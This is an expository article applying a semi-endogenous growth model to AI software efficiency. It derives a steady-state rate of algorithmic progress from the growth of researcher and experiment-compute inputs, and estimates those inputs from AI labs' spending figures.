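# Steady-state rates of algorithmic progress implied by growing researcher and compute inputs

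## Software efficiency, research inputs and growth rates

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in the methods developers use to build and train AI systems, as distinct from better chips and bigger budgets. Its most measurable effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less computation than it did a few years earlier. A model from growth economics relates the pace of such improvement to the growth of the resources that go into research. Applied to AI, the model predicts how fast software should improve when the number of researchers and the computing power they use for experiments both grow at steady rates while new ideas get harder to find.

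### What software efficiency measures

Software efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute (measured in arithmetic operations) needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the required compute halves, A doubles.

The usual example is AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much training compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet's 79.1 percent accuracy on the ImageNet photographs, where an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the classifier's top five guesses. They calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image, the images per pass through the data, and the number of passes needed to reach that accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed a forty-fourth of AlexNet's compute, so A rose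 44-fold in seven years on this task. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the same result as a 97.7 percent reduction in compute (1 − 1/44).

Training efficiency depends on the total number of operations, which can fall even when each pass through the data takes more of them. GoogLeNet, an early successor to AlexNet, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but used more than twice as many operations per pass, for a net gain of 4.3 times. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes and half the operations per pass, for a net gain of about 44 times.

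Better chips do not affect A, because an operation counts the same on a slow chip as on a fast one. Hernandez and Brown estimate that hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years) would have become 11 times more efficient over the same seven years. The two gains multiply, so someone with both the 2019 network and chips on that trend could match AlexNet for about 1/484 of the original cost (own arithmetic). A fall in dollar cost is therefore a poor measure of software progress. In DawnBench, a public competition to train image classifiers cheaply, the cost of reaching the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network than AlexNet, fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown measured a fall of only about a factor of 10 in the operations needed for that accuracy. Cheaper cloud computing and fuller use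 of each chip's capacity account for a good part of the difference.

Bigger budgets also do not change A. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, mostly because developers bought more of it. This made AI systems much more capable but did not reduce the compute needed for any fixed result. "Effective compute" is the product of physical compute and software efficiency. Hernandez and Brown estimate that it grew 7.5 million-fold for the largest runs over those six years, which implies a 25-fold contribution from software (own arithmetic).

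This definition measures only how much less computing developers need to repeat an old achievement. Hernandez and Brown think that new capabilities probably make up a larger part of AI progress than the efficiency gains they could observe. The definition also covers only training, not the computing needed to run a system. It does, however, provide the clearly defined number that the growth model needs. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies the same idea to the chess engine Stockfish, whose efficiency rises when a new version plays as well as the old one with less computing.

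### Researchers and experiments

Raising A takes two inputs. Researcher labour, L, is the number of people doing AI research. Experiment compute, E, is the computing power they use for research runs, as opposed to the final training of a model for release. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a press report that OpenAI spent about a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024.

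A new idea might need both researchers and compute because someone has to think of a change to the training method and then test whether it works. Theory seldom settles whether a change will work, so researchers train one model with it and one without it and compare them. A laboratory with many researchers but few chips would accumulate untested proposals, and extra chips would be of little use if it had too few people to come up with changes worth testing.

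It is much less clear how far researchers and compute can substitute for each other. Careful researchers can save compute by choosing better experiments or running them at small scale. If results at a thousandth of full size reliably carry over, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But some ideas may be testable only near the scale of the largest current models, and these tests will need more compute as those models grow.

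Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily researchers and research compute substitute for each other, using data on four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024. Their measure was the elasticity of substitution, which captures how readily firms shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. The inputs are substitutes if it is above one and complements if it is below one. When they counted raw research compute, the estimate was 2.58, which implies easy substitution. When they counted the number of near-frontier experiments that the compute could support, it was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution at all. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because there were only 27 observations and, for lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu set research compute at one third of training compute for every firm in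 every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. A more recent theoretical paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), does not resolve the question either. It allows that experimental compute could be a bottleneck but does not model that possibility.

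Counting only researchers as an input is risky. Erdil and colleagues give the growth of experiment compute as an example of an input that a researcher count would miss. If an analyst credits researchers with progress that came partly from more compute, the analyst will overestimate their productivity, and a forecast for a world with more researchers but no more chips will be too high. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article from Epoch AI, where Erdil and colleagues worked when they wrote their survey, adds a historical reason for caution. Hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms.

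Headcount also leaves out the research that AI systems now do. Whitfill and Wu count only human staff as research labour through 2024. They are comfortable with that assumption up to 2023 and call it borderline for 2024.

### Growth rates, yearly multiples and doubling times

People describe the speed of AI progress as a yearly multiple, a doubling time or a percentage. The growth model instead uses the continuous growth rate, g, which is the yearly change in a quantity's natural logarithm. For a quantity that triples every year, g is ln 3, or about 1.10. The yearly multiple is e^g, and the doubling time in years is (ln 2)/g, or about 0.693/g.

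| Yearly multiple | Continuous rate g (per year) | Doubling time | Compute needed for the same result, one year on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.41 | 20.5 months | 67% |
| 2× | 0.69 | 12 months | 50% |
| 3× | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 33% |
| 10× | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 10% |

The last column applies when the growing quantity is software efficiency.

At high growth rates, the continuous rate differs substantially from the percentage increase over a year. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) converts Moore's law to an annual rate with the "rule of 70", which divides 70 by the doubling time in years. A doubling time of two years gives 35 percent a year. This is the continuous rate, 0.35, but the quantity rises by 41 percent over a full year because growth compounds within the year. The difference is negligible for a national economy growing at 2 percent, but a continuous rate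 of 1.10 would be expressed as "110 percent a year" when the quantity rises by 200 percent.

When quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add. The 44-fold software gain over seven years is a rate of 0.54 a year, and the 11-fold hardware gain is 0.34. Together they make 0.88 a year, or growth by a factor of about 2.4 each year (own arithmetic). When one quantity is proportional to a power of another, its growth rate is the other's multiplied by the exponent, so a quantity that moves as the square root of another grows at half its rate. Most of the algebra of steady growth uses these two rules.

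### Where the model comes from

The economists who built the model wanted to explain why output per person in rich countries has kept rising for well over a century. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, attributed this growth to the fact that any number of firms can use a design at once without paying to invent it again, whereas a machine can be in only one factory at a time. Designs therefore accumulate without limit, and later researchers can build on all of them. Romer observed that an engineer today may have had no more schooling than one a hundred years ago but still gets more done because of everything discovered in between.

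Romer made the strong assumption that the output of new designs is proportional both to the skilled labour in research and to the stock of existing designs. Each researcher's output therefore rises in proportion to the stock, and a constant research force sustains constant percentage growth for ever. If a thousand researchers raise productivity by 2 percent this year, the same thousand will raise it by 2 percent in every later year, and two thousand would raise it by 4 percent. Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". Whether research opportunities were petering out was an empirical question, and he saw no evidence in recent history that they were.

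Jones (1995) tested Romer's assumption against historical data. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to more than 400,000 in 1987. On Romer's assumption, growth should have become several times faster. Jones looked at total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, and found no clear trend in its growth rate in the United States or Germany and a decline in France and Japan. Ideas cross borders, so a single country may be the wrong unit to test, but Jones pointed out that pooling the four countries does not change the result, because research effort rose in all of them and growth did not speed up in any.

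Jones's revised model, which *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) develops in full, keeps most of Romer's structure but drops the assumption that research output is exactly proportional to existing knowledge. Existing knowledge may still help researchers, but not enough to keep percentage growth constant, so each further percent of improvement takes more effort than the last. With a fixed number of researchers, growth keeps slowing. Steady growth requires a research force that keeps growing, and the rate of progress settles at the growth rate of research effort times a constant. A subsidy that causes a one-time doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress for a while and leaves productivity permanently higher, but the growth rate gradually returns to its earlier level.

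In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern everywhere they looked across industries, products and firms, with research effort rising substantially and research productivity falling sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's law. Chip density kept doubling at the same pace, but sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of the period they studied as in the early 1970s.

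The constant linking the two growth rates is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times productivity eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. Epoch AI reports that Bloom and colleagues' figure for the American economy as a whole is about 0.32, and that its own replication gives a median of about 0.25. At 0.32, an economy that doubled its research effort would end up about 25 percent more productive than it would otherwise have been (own arithmetic). The value for chips is much higher. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over four to five decades, a growth rate of 0.06 or 0.07 a year, and this sustained a growth rate of 0.35 a year in chip density, which implies an r of around 5 (own arithmetic, in line with the estimates in Jones's 2021 review). Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but at such different rates that neither value can simply be applied to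 AI software.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the phrase "harder to find", but an essay published by the OECD, which reviews the debate, finds considerable agreement about the data, which show that constant proportional gains have tended to require growing research effort. Much of the disagreement is about the cause, since badly run research institutions could produce the same data as a dwindling supply of good ideas. The distinction matters for a projection only if the cause is about to change.

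AI software is an unusual case for this model because a young field can expand very quickly from its small base, while a national research force cannot outgrow the population forever. AI experiments also run on hardware that improves every year. Erdil and colleagues consider the model appropriate wherever exponential growth in inputs should eventually lead to exponential growth in efficiency, possibly after a period of adjustment. If AI is such a field, the known growth rates of researchers and experiment compute imply a rate of software improvement, which can be compared with the actual rate.

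## Deriving the steady growth rate

The growth model consists of an equation for the current speed of progress, which economists call a law of motion, and a rule that combines researchers and compute into a single research input.

g_A = θ A^(−β) R^λ

R = E^ε L^(1−ε)

### What the symbols mean

The left side of the law, g_A, is the continuous growth rate of software efficiency A. On the right, R is research effort, an index that combines experiment compute E and researcher labour L. Compute has weight ε, which is between zero and one, and labour has weight 1 − ε. If experiment compute rises by 1 percent and labour stays the same, research effort rises by ε percent. When ε is 0.5, R is the square root of the product EL. The inputs could also be combined in other ways.

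Because the two weights add up to one, doubling both inputs doubles R. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption loses no generality. R has no natural units, so λ can account for any advantage or disadvantage of scale.

The parallel-effort exponent λ measures how strongly the current rate of progress responds to effort. Doubling effort doubles the rate if λ is 1, but if λ is 0.5 it multiplies the rate by only 1.41, because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.

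The difficulty exponent β measures how much past progress slows further progress. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given effort produces, while at β = 0.5 it takes a quadrupling of A to have the same effect. Jones puts β at about 3 for the American economy (taking λ as 1) and about 0.2 for computer chips. Doubling productivity therefore makes the next percent of improvement eight times as hard in the economy as a whole and about 15 percent harder in chips (own arithmetic).

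The constant θ covers all other factors that affect research productivity and stay fixed over time. It also absorbs the choice of units.

Many papers write the law for the absolute gain in A per year, dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) R^λ, which is the same equation multiplied through by A. If β is between 0 and 1, existing software helps researchers find further absolute gains, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant with R fixed. If β is above 1, even absolute gains get harder as A grows. Romer originally assumed β = 0 and λ = 1.

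### From the law to the steady rate

Start by taking natural logarithms of both sides, which turns products into sums and exponents into multipliers:

ln g_A = ln θ − β ln A + λ[ε ln E + (1−ε) ln L]

This is the law in another form and needs no new assumption, except that all the quantities are positive. Now differentiate with respect to time, which turns each logarithm into a growth rate:

(dg_A/dt)/g_A = −β g_A + λ[ε g_E + (1−ε) g_L]

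This step requires θ, β, λ and ε to be constant. If θ were rising, for example, its growth rate would appear as an extra term on the right-hand side. The step also assumes that the efficiency researchers improve and the efficiency that makes further ideas harder to find are the same quantity, A.

The third step assumes that experiment compute and staff each grow at a constant rate, and looks for a state in which g_A is constant as well. The left side is then zero:

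β g_A = λ[ε g_E + (1−ε) g_L]

Dividing by β, which is possible only if β is not zero, gives the steady rate:

g_A = (λ/β)[ε g_E + (1−ε) g_L]

The bracketed term is the growth rate of research effort, g_R, and λ/β is the returns to research, r, so software efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort.

The differentiated equation also shows why a field should converge to the steady rate. Its right side is negative when g_A is above that rate and positive when g_A is below it, so g_A always moves toward the steady rate. This holds for any positive β, and g_A never overshoots. More complex models may not converge. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) combines a research sector with saving and physical capital, and derives conditions under which the steady path is stable. When those conditions fail, the innovation process itself can produce instability and cycles.

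### An invented example

Suppose that a field's research staff doubles every year and its experiment compute triples. The growth rates are 0.69 for staff and 1.10 for compute. With ε at 0.5, research effort grows at their average, 0.90 a year, or about 2.4-fold. Let λ be 0.5. The result then depends on β (own arithmetic):

| β | r = λ/β | g_A (per year) | Yearly multiple of A | Doubling time of A |
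|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.4× | 9 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.6× | 19 months |

Compute accounts for 61 percent of the growth in effort even though the two inputs have equal weights, because it grows faster. Any equal values of λ and β, such as λ = β = 1, would give the same 9-month doubling time, since only their ratio enters the formula.

### Levels and growth rates

Neither θ nor the size of the research force appears in the steady-rate formula. To see what they do, solve the law of motion for A on the steady path:

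A = (θ/g_A)^(1/β) R^(λ/β)

A larger θ or a larger R raises A at every date but does not change its growth rate. Doubling θ quadruples A if β is 0.5 and doubles it if β is 1. Two fields whose inputs grow at the same rate will therefore improve at the same rate in the long run, even if one employs ten times as many people.

A one-off doubling of staff works the same way. In the example with β = 0.5, if staff numbers double overnight and then resume their usual growth, research effort rises by 41 percent and g_A jumps from 0.90 to 1.07. The faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so g_A drifts back towards 0.90. A ends up 41 percent higher than it would have been, and the field settles at a constant lead of a little under five months over its old schedule (own arithmetic).

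Jones argues that better training for researchers also has only a level effect, unless its quality can keep rising exponentially. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive and every researcher gets 20 years, the workforce is more productive by a fixed factor.

A fixed delay between research effort and its results does not change the steady growth rate in this model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list slow processes among the possible brakes on AI progress and note that a training run can take three months or more. If every unit of research effort produced its results three months late, A would run three months behind schedule but grow at the same steady rate (own arithmetic). Delays that kept getting longer could lower that rate.

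Level effects can still be large. Jones estimates that population growth, the only permanent source of growth in that model, accounts for about 20 percent of the growth in American output per person since 1950. The rest came from changes that cannot continue forever, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research. One-off changes could likewise contribute heavily to a decade of rapid AI progress, and the steady-rate formula would not separate out their contribution.

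If the inputs stop growing, the bracket and the steady rate are both zero, but A keeps rising. Jones solves the law for any history of research effort and finds that A^β increases in proportion to the cumulative total of R^λ. With constant effort, that total grows by the same amount every year, so A rises in a straight line if β is 1. In the second row of the table, freezing both inputs would leave A growing by 45 percent of its starting value each year, or 45 percent in the first year, 31 percent in the second and 24 percent in the third relative to the previous year (own arithmetic). The percentage keeps falling towards zero while A rises without limit. A approaches a finite maximum only if research effort shrinks at a steady rate.

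When β = 0, there is no steady growth rate while inputs are growing. Past progress does not make further progress harder, so the law reduces to g_A = θR^λ and the growth rate rises with research effort. With the example's inputs and λ, the growth rate would double every 19 months (own arithmetic). The history of computer chips is evidence against β = 0, since an 18-fold rise in research effort left the growth rate of chip density roughly unchanged.

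### Are the exponents constant?

The derivation treats β and λ as constants, though there is no deep reason why they should be. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that in models where AI does the research, choosing a power law can decide the answer in advance. A power law allows only growth that is exponential or slower, or growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Other equations, such as dA/dt = A log A, give growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

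The steady rate is just as sensitive to the form of the equation. If research difficulty rose in proportion to the logarithm of A instead of a power of A, ideas would still get harder to find. But exponentially growing inputs would push g_A up indefinitely, so there would be no steady rate (own arithmetic).

Cunningham and colleagues reply that the exponents need not be universal constants. They repeat the derivation with the elasticities that hold at a given time and find that the ratio of g_A to g_R still equals the returns to research, as long as g_A is roughly constant. They consider this a reasonable benchmark because algorithmic progress has historically been smooth, but they don't expect it to hold if AI greatly speeds up its own development.

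This is a good defence of the formula as a description of the past, but a weaker one of its use in forecasting, which requires assuming that the measured ratio will still hold when A is much higher. Chan and colleagues say their own projection holds only if r stays at its historical level.

The steady-state formula can also misdescribe the past if progress was not smooth. Erdil and colleagues found that the efficiency of the chess engine Stockfish grew by 55 percent a year, while research input, measured by the number of tests its developers ran, grew by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted the full law of motion to the detailed record, which includes a sudden jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network, they got an r of 0.825, about a third of the steady-state estimate.

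To get a quantity that suits the law, Erdil and colleagues converted Stockfish's Elo points, the usual rating of chess strength, into an efficiency multiple that doubles about every 99 points. That is sensible, but it makes a constant β partly a result of how the analyst chose to measure progress.

### Can one number stand for software efficiency?

Software improves at different rates depending on the scale and the task. Erdil and colleagues note that an innovation may save proportionally more compute in large applications than in small ones, and that the compute needed to pass a narrow benchmark may fall sharply while the compute needed for a broad one hardly changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates, for the main phase of language-model training, of 1.5-fold improvement a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The corresponding doubling times are about 20 and 9 months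 (own arithmetic), as far apart as the two rows of the invented example.

Scale dependence would undermine the model most if new algorithms were useful only to developers with ever more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithms improve capabilities only up to a limit set by the size of the training run. Progress in A would then look steady while compute was growing, but would stop improving capabilities once compute stalled. They respond that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to build at large scale. If compute were fixed, developers would look for methods that got more out of small training runs. This is plausible, but it supports the prospect of continued progress more than the use of a single A.

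The parts of a system may also improve at different speeds. If training requires two processes and their compute use adds up, the one that improves more slowly eventually uses most of the compute, so overall efficiency ends up growing steadily at that process's rate. Suppose the two start out using equal amounts of compute and their efficiencies grow at rates of 1.4 and 0.4 a year. Overall efficiency grows at 0.9 a year at first, but the rate falls towards 0.4 (own arithmetic).

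*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar objection to treating research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. The paper instead divides research into tasks and separates the share of tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them. But it keeps the same law of motion, with one underlying level of technology and constant λ and β. It also still lets quantity make up for quality within each task, which its author finds easier to accept than for research as a whole.

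The case for using a single A is mostly practical. Erdil and colleagues describe two ways to measure it. One is to fix a benchmark and a performance threshold, and the other is to fit a statistical model that averages over many systems. They find neither method fully satisfactory but consider both better than having no measure. An estimate of r based on either method applies only to the tasks and scales used to produce it.

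### Do the inputs come from outside?

The formula takes the growth of staff and compute as given, but AI companies hire people and buy chips partly because their software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable systems bring in revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces more capable systems. Statistical work also has to contend with reverse causation. If money flows into a field whenever it looks promising, a correlation between effort and progress may partly reflect the effect of progress on effort. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias their chess estimates in either direction, and they could not find a way to correct for it.

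Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, show what happens when capital, which includes the computers used for research, comes from inside the model. In their economy, a fixed share of output goes into new capital, and better technology raises output. Only the labour force grows at a rate set from outside. Translated into the symbols used here, their steady rate is

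g_A = λ g_L/(β − λε)

This agrees with the earlier formula, because capital on the steady path grows at g_L + g_A, and substituting that for g_E gives the same result (own arithmetic). But staff growth has a larger effect on g_A when compute responds through investment. With all three parameters at 0.5, an extra percentage point of staff growth then adds two points to g_A, compared with half a point if compute growth is fixed. Besiroglu and colleagues have to assume that λε is smaller than β, because otherwise the feedback is too strong for a steady rate to exist.

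Jones answers the same worry about population by noting that population growth is a historical fact, so one can take it as given and ask what it implies. An analyst studying past AI progress can likewise put the observed growth of staff and compute into the formula without explaining why companies spent the money. But a forecast that changes staff growth while holding compute growth at its old rate may describe something no company would do.

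### Is there a ceiling?

With a positive steady rate, A rises without limit, and the compute needed for any fixed result shrinks towards zero. This cannot continue forever, because training a system must take at least some computation. Some parts of the software may reach their limits early. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If kernels already use the chip at 50 percent efficiency, they can improve by at most a factor of two. Jones allows for a ceiling on technology as a whole, in the form of a best possible idea.

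Ord gives the modellers' usual answer, that an equation can be useful over a limited range. Many processes grow exponentially for a long time before they level off, and a model of the early part may hold across many orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on its basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This shows that the ceiling for that task was at least 700 times the 2019 level of efficiency, but not how much room is left. A distant ceiling would have almost no effect on the growth rates measured today, so a good fit to past data cannot rule one out.

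## Combining researcher growth and compute growth

The steady-rate formula needs a single growth rate for research effort, but a lab's staff and its experiment compute seldom grow at the same speed. With the index R = E^ε L^(1−ε), the combined rate is a weighted average:

g_R = ε g_E + (1−ε) g_L

The growth rate of research effort always lies between the two input rates. An error of 0.1 in ε moves it by a tenth of the gap between them. If staff and compute both tripled every year, research effort would triple too, whatever ε was. The value of ε matters much only when the inputs grow at very different rates, such as when one has stopped growing.

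### Estimating the weight from a budget

Measuring ε directly would require a lab to give its research teams random amounts of compute and staff and compare their results. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see this experiment but concede that it is expensive. They instead infer ε from a lab's budget, using a standard result in economics that applies if the lab buys its inputs as cheaply as possible.

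Let p be the price of a unit of compute and w the yearly cost of a researcher. The lab wants a certain amount of research effort and chooses E and L to make pE + wL as small as it can. At the cheapest mix, moving a dollar from one input to the other cannot increase research effort. In symbols,

p = μ ∂R/∂E and w = μ ∂R/∂L

where μ is the cost of one more unit of research effort. Now multiply the first equation by E and the second by L. The elasticity ε is (∂R/∂E)(E/R) by definition, so E ∂R/∂E equals εR. R has constant returns (doubling both inputs doubles it), so labour's elasticity is 1 − ε. Therefore

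pE = μεR and wL = μ(1−ε)R

Total spending is μR, and compute's share of it is ε.

Suppose a lab spends $2 billion a year on experiment compute and $1 billion on researchers. If ε were 0.5, moving $10 million from compute to researchers would cut compute by 0.5 percent and raise staff by 1 percent. The compute cut would lower research effort by 0.25 percent and the added staff would raise it by 0.5 percent, so the lab would get more research effort for the same money and should keep shifting. If ε is two thirds, the loss and the gain are both 0.33 percent, and the lab has no reason to change how it splits its spending (own arithmetic).

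### When labs do not minimise costs

The argument assumes that a lab can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. Chips are often scarce, and a lab that cannot get enough of them would pay more than p for an extra one, so compute's share of spending understates ε. If an extra chip were worth twice its price to the lab in the example, the true ε would be 0.8 instead of 0.67 (own arithmetic). A shortage of good researchers makes compute's share overstate ε.

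Some of the money also buys things other than research. A company may hire a famous researcher partly to help it raise capital, and a lab may sign a large chip contract because it expects to need the chips for customers in two years. Neither expense is good evidence of what compute or labour contributes to research today.

Labs can also misjudge what an extra unit of each input is worth. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares remain informative in that case, because they reflect the company's beliefs about that value. This is a fair defence, but beliefs in such a young field could be very wrong, and labs that copy one another's budgets would share the error.

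### How fast the inputs have grown

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025. Whitfill and Wu found the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic over 2022–2024. These figures count all employees, so they match the growth of researcher labour only if research staff remained a constant share of the total, which is doubtful because the companies were also building sales and support teams.

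OpenAI's staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 2025, and its annual spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year. The computing capacity of the world's AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Newer compute figures are less regular. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, a much lower growth rate than 1.3. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's October filing for a stock-market listing, that this expense rose from $2.334 billion in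 the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. Like OpenAI's 2026 figure, Anthropic's total covers every use of compute, including serving a customer base that grew very quickly.

| Input | Period | Yearly multiple | Continuous rate (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff, frontier labs | 2023–2025 | 2–3× | 0.69–1.10 |
| Total staff, OpenAI | late 2022–2025 | 2.3× | 0.85 |
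| Compute spending, OpenAI | late 2022–2025 | 3.7× | 1.30 |
| R&D compute spending, OpenAI | 2024–2025 (projected) | 1.8× | 0.59 |
| All compute spending, OpenAI | 2025–2026 (committed) | about 3× | 1.10 |
| Compute and infrastructure expense, Anthropic | first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 3.8× | 1.34 |
| World AI chip capacity | recent trend | 3.3× | 1.19 |

The conversions between multiples and rates are own arithmetic.

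A lab's compute can grow faster than the world's stock of chips only if the lab takes a larger share of that stock. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so the leading labs still have some room to increase their share. Once they can't increase it further, they can keep up their pace only if the world builds chips and data centres faster, and yearly investment is already close to $1 trillion.

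Some AI developers rent most of their compute, so chip ownership is a poor guide to how much each one has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) instead estimates how much each developer uses. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Counting owned chips would therefore attribute some of those companies' experiments to SpaceX.

### How much compute goes to experiments

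Companies rarely publish how they split compute between experiments and the final training of released models. Epoch AI reconstructed the split for OpenAI in 2024 from press reports of documents shown to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. It then combined training and research into a total of $5 billion for R&D compute, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two.

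Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give roughly $390 million (own arithmetic). The final runs for all released models, including GPT-4.5, accounted for only about a tenth of the $5 billion.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. The MiniMax estimate depends heavily on one video model, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

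Most R&D compute goes to something other than the final training runs, but not all of that is experiments in the growth model's sense. Some of it generates synthetic training data or trains models that the company never releases. The shares are also measured in spending. Chips sit idle more often during research, while a job restarts or somebody looks for a bug, so experiments make up a smaller share of arithmetic operations than of spending.

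These shares affect the growth rate of E only if they change. If experiments always took the same fraction of a lab's compute, E would grow at the same rate as total compute. The three estimates each cover roughly one year, which is too short to tell whether the fraction is stable. OpenAI's R&D compute grew more slowly from 2024 to 2025 than its total compute spending had grown on average since 2022, which is some reason to doubt that the fraction is stable.

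### Compute's share of research spending

OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024, so the $1 billion for research compute was 59 percent of the combined total. Compute's share rises to about 75 percent after counting only research staff, adding their equity and including a broader set of R&D costs. The middle of this range is 67 percent.

Epoch AI has since published a breakdown for three companies, which allows a rough check. The last column is own arithmetic.

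| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4,100 million | $2,900 million, including all other costs | at least 59% |

Epoch calls the Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they come from press reports of the company's projections. Excluding final training runs, using the fractions Denain and Wu estimated, lowers the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai to about 70 percent. Excluding staff who do no research would raise them again. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that put researcher salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model.

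These figures agree well with two thirds, but the agreement may be misleading. The 59 percent for OpenAI counts only $1 billion of research compute. If, as Epoch estimates, about $4.5 billion of OpenAI's R&D compute went to something other than final training runs, compute's share was 87 percent before counting equity (own arithmetic). Including staff equity, a large expense at these companies, would lower that share, but an ε of 0.8 would not be surprising.

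### Research effort growing at about 1.15 a year

With ε at two thirds, OpenAI's input growth since 2022 gives

g_R = (2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 0.87 + 0.28 = 1.15

Research effort at that rate grows 3.2-fold a year and doubles about every seven months. Compute accounts for three quarters of the growth.

The uncertainty about ε has little effect on the rate, which is 1.12 at ε = 0.59, 1.19 at 0.75, and 1.24 at 0.87 (own arithmetic). Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a weight by assuming that staff and experiment compute both triple each year, so research effort also triples, at a rate of 1.10.

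The estimate of experiment compute growth is much less reliable. If we instead use 0.59, the growth rate of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2025, in place of the 1.3, research effort grows at only 0.68, or about twofold a year. The 0.59 covers a single year and is partly a projection, so it should not replace a three-year average. But a steady-state calculation needs the growth rate of the compute that researchers used, and the 1.3 is for the whole company's compute.

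The growth rate of 1.3 for OpenAI's compute also measures dollars spent, while E counts operations. As computing gets cheaper, a given budget buys more operations each year. If the price of an operation fell at the pace of Moore's law, 0.34 a year, OpenAI's compute grew at 1.64 instead of 1.3, and research effort at 1.38 instead of 1.15 (own arithmetic). Cunningham and colleagues show that, in general, the growth of research effort equals the growth of total R&D spending minus the growth of an index of input prices, with each price weighted by its share of spending. They know of no ready-made index for AI research, where compute prices fall fast and wages do not.

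These corrections point in opposite directions, and 1.15 is a reasonable central figure for 2022 to 2025, though values from about 0.7 to 1.4 are hard to exclude.

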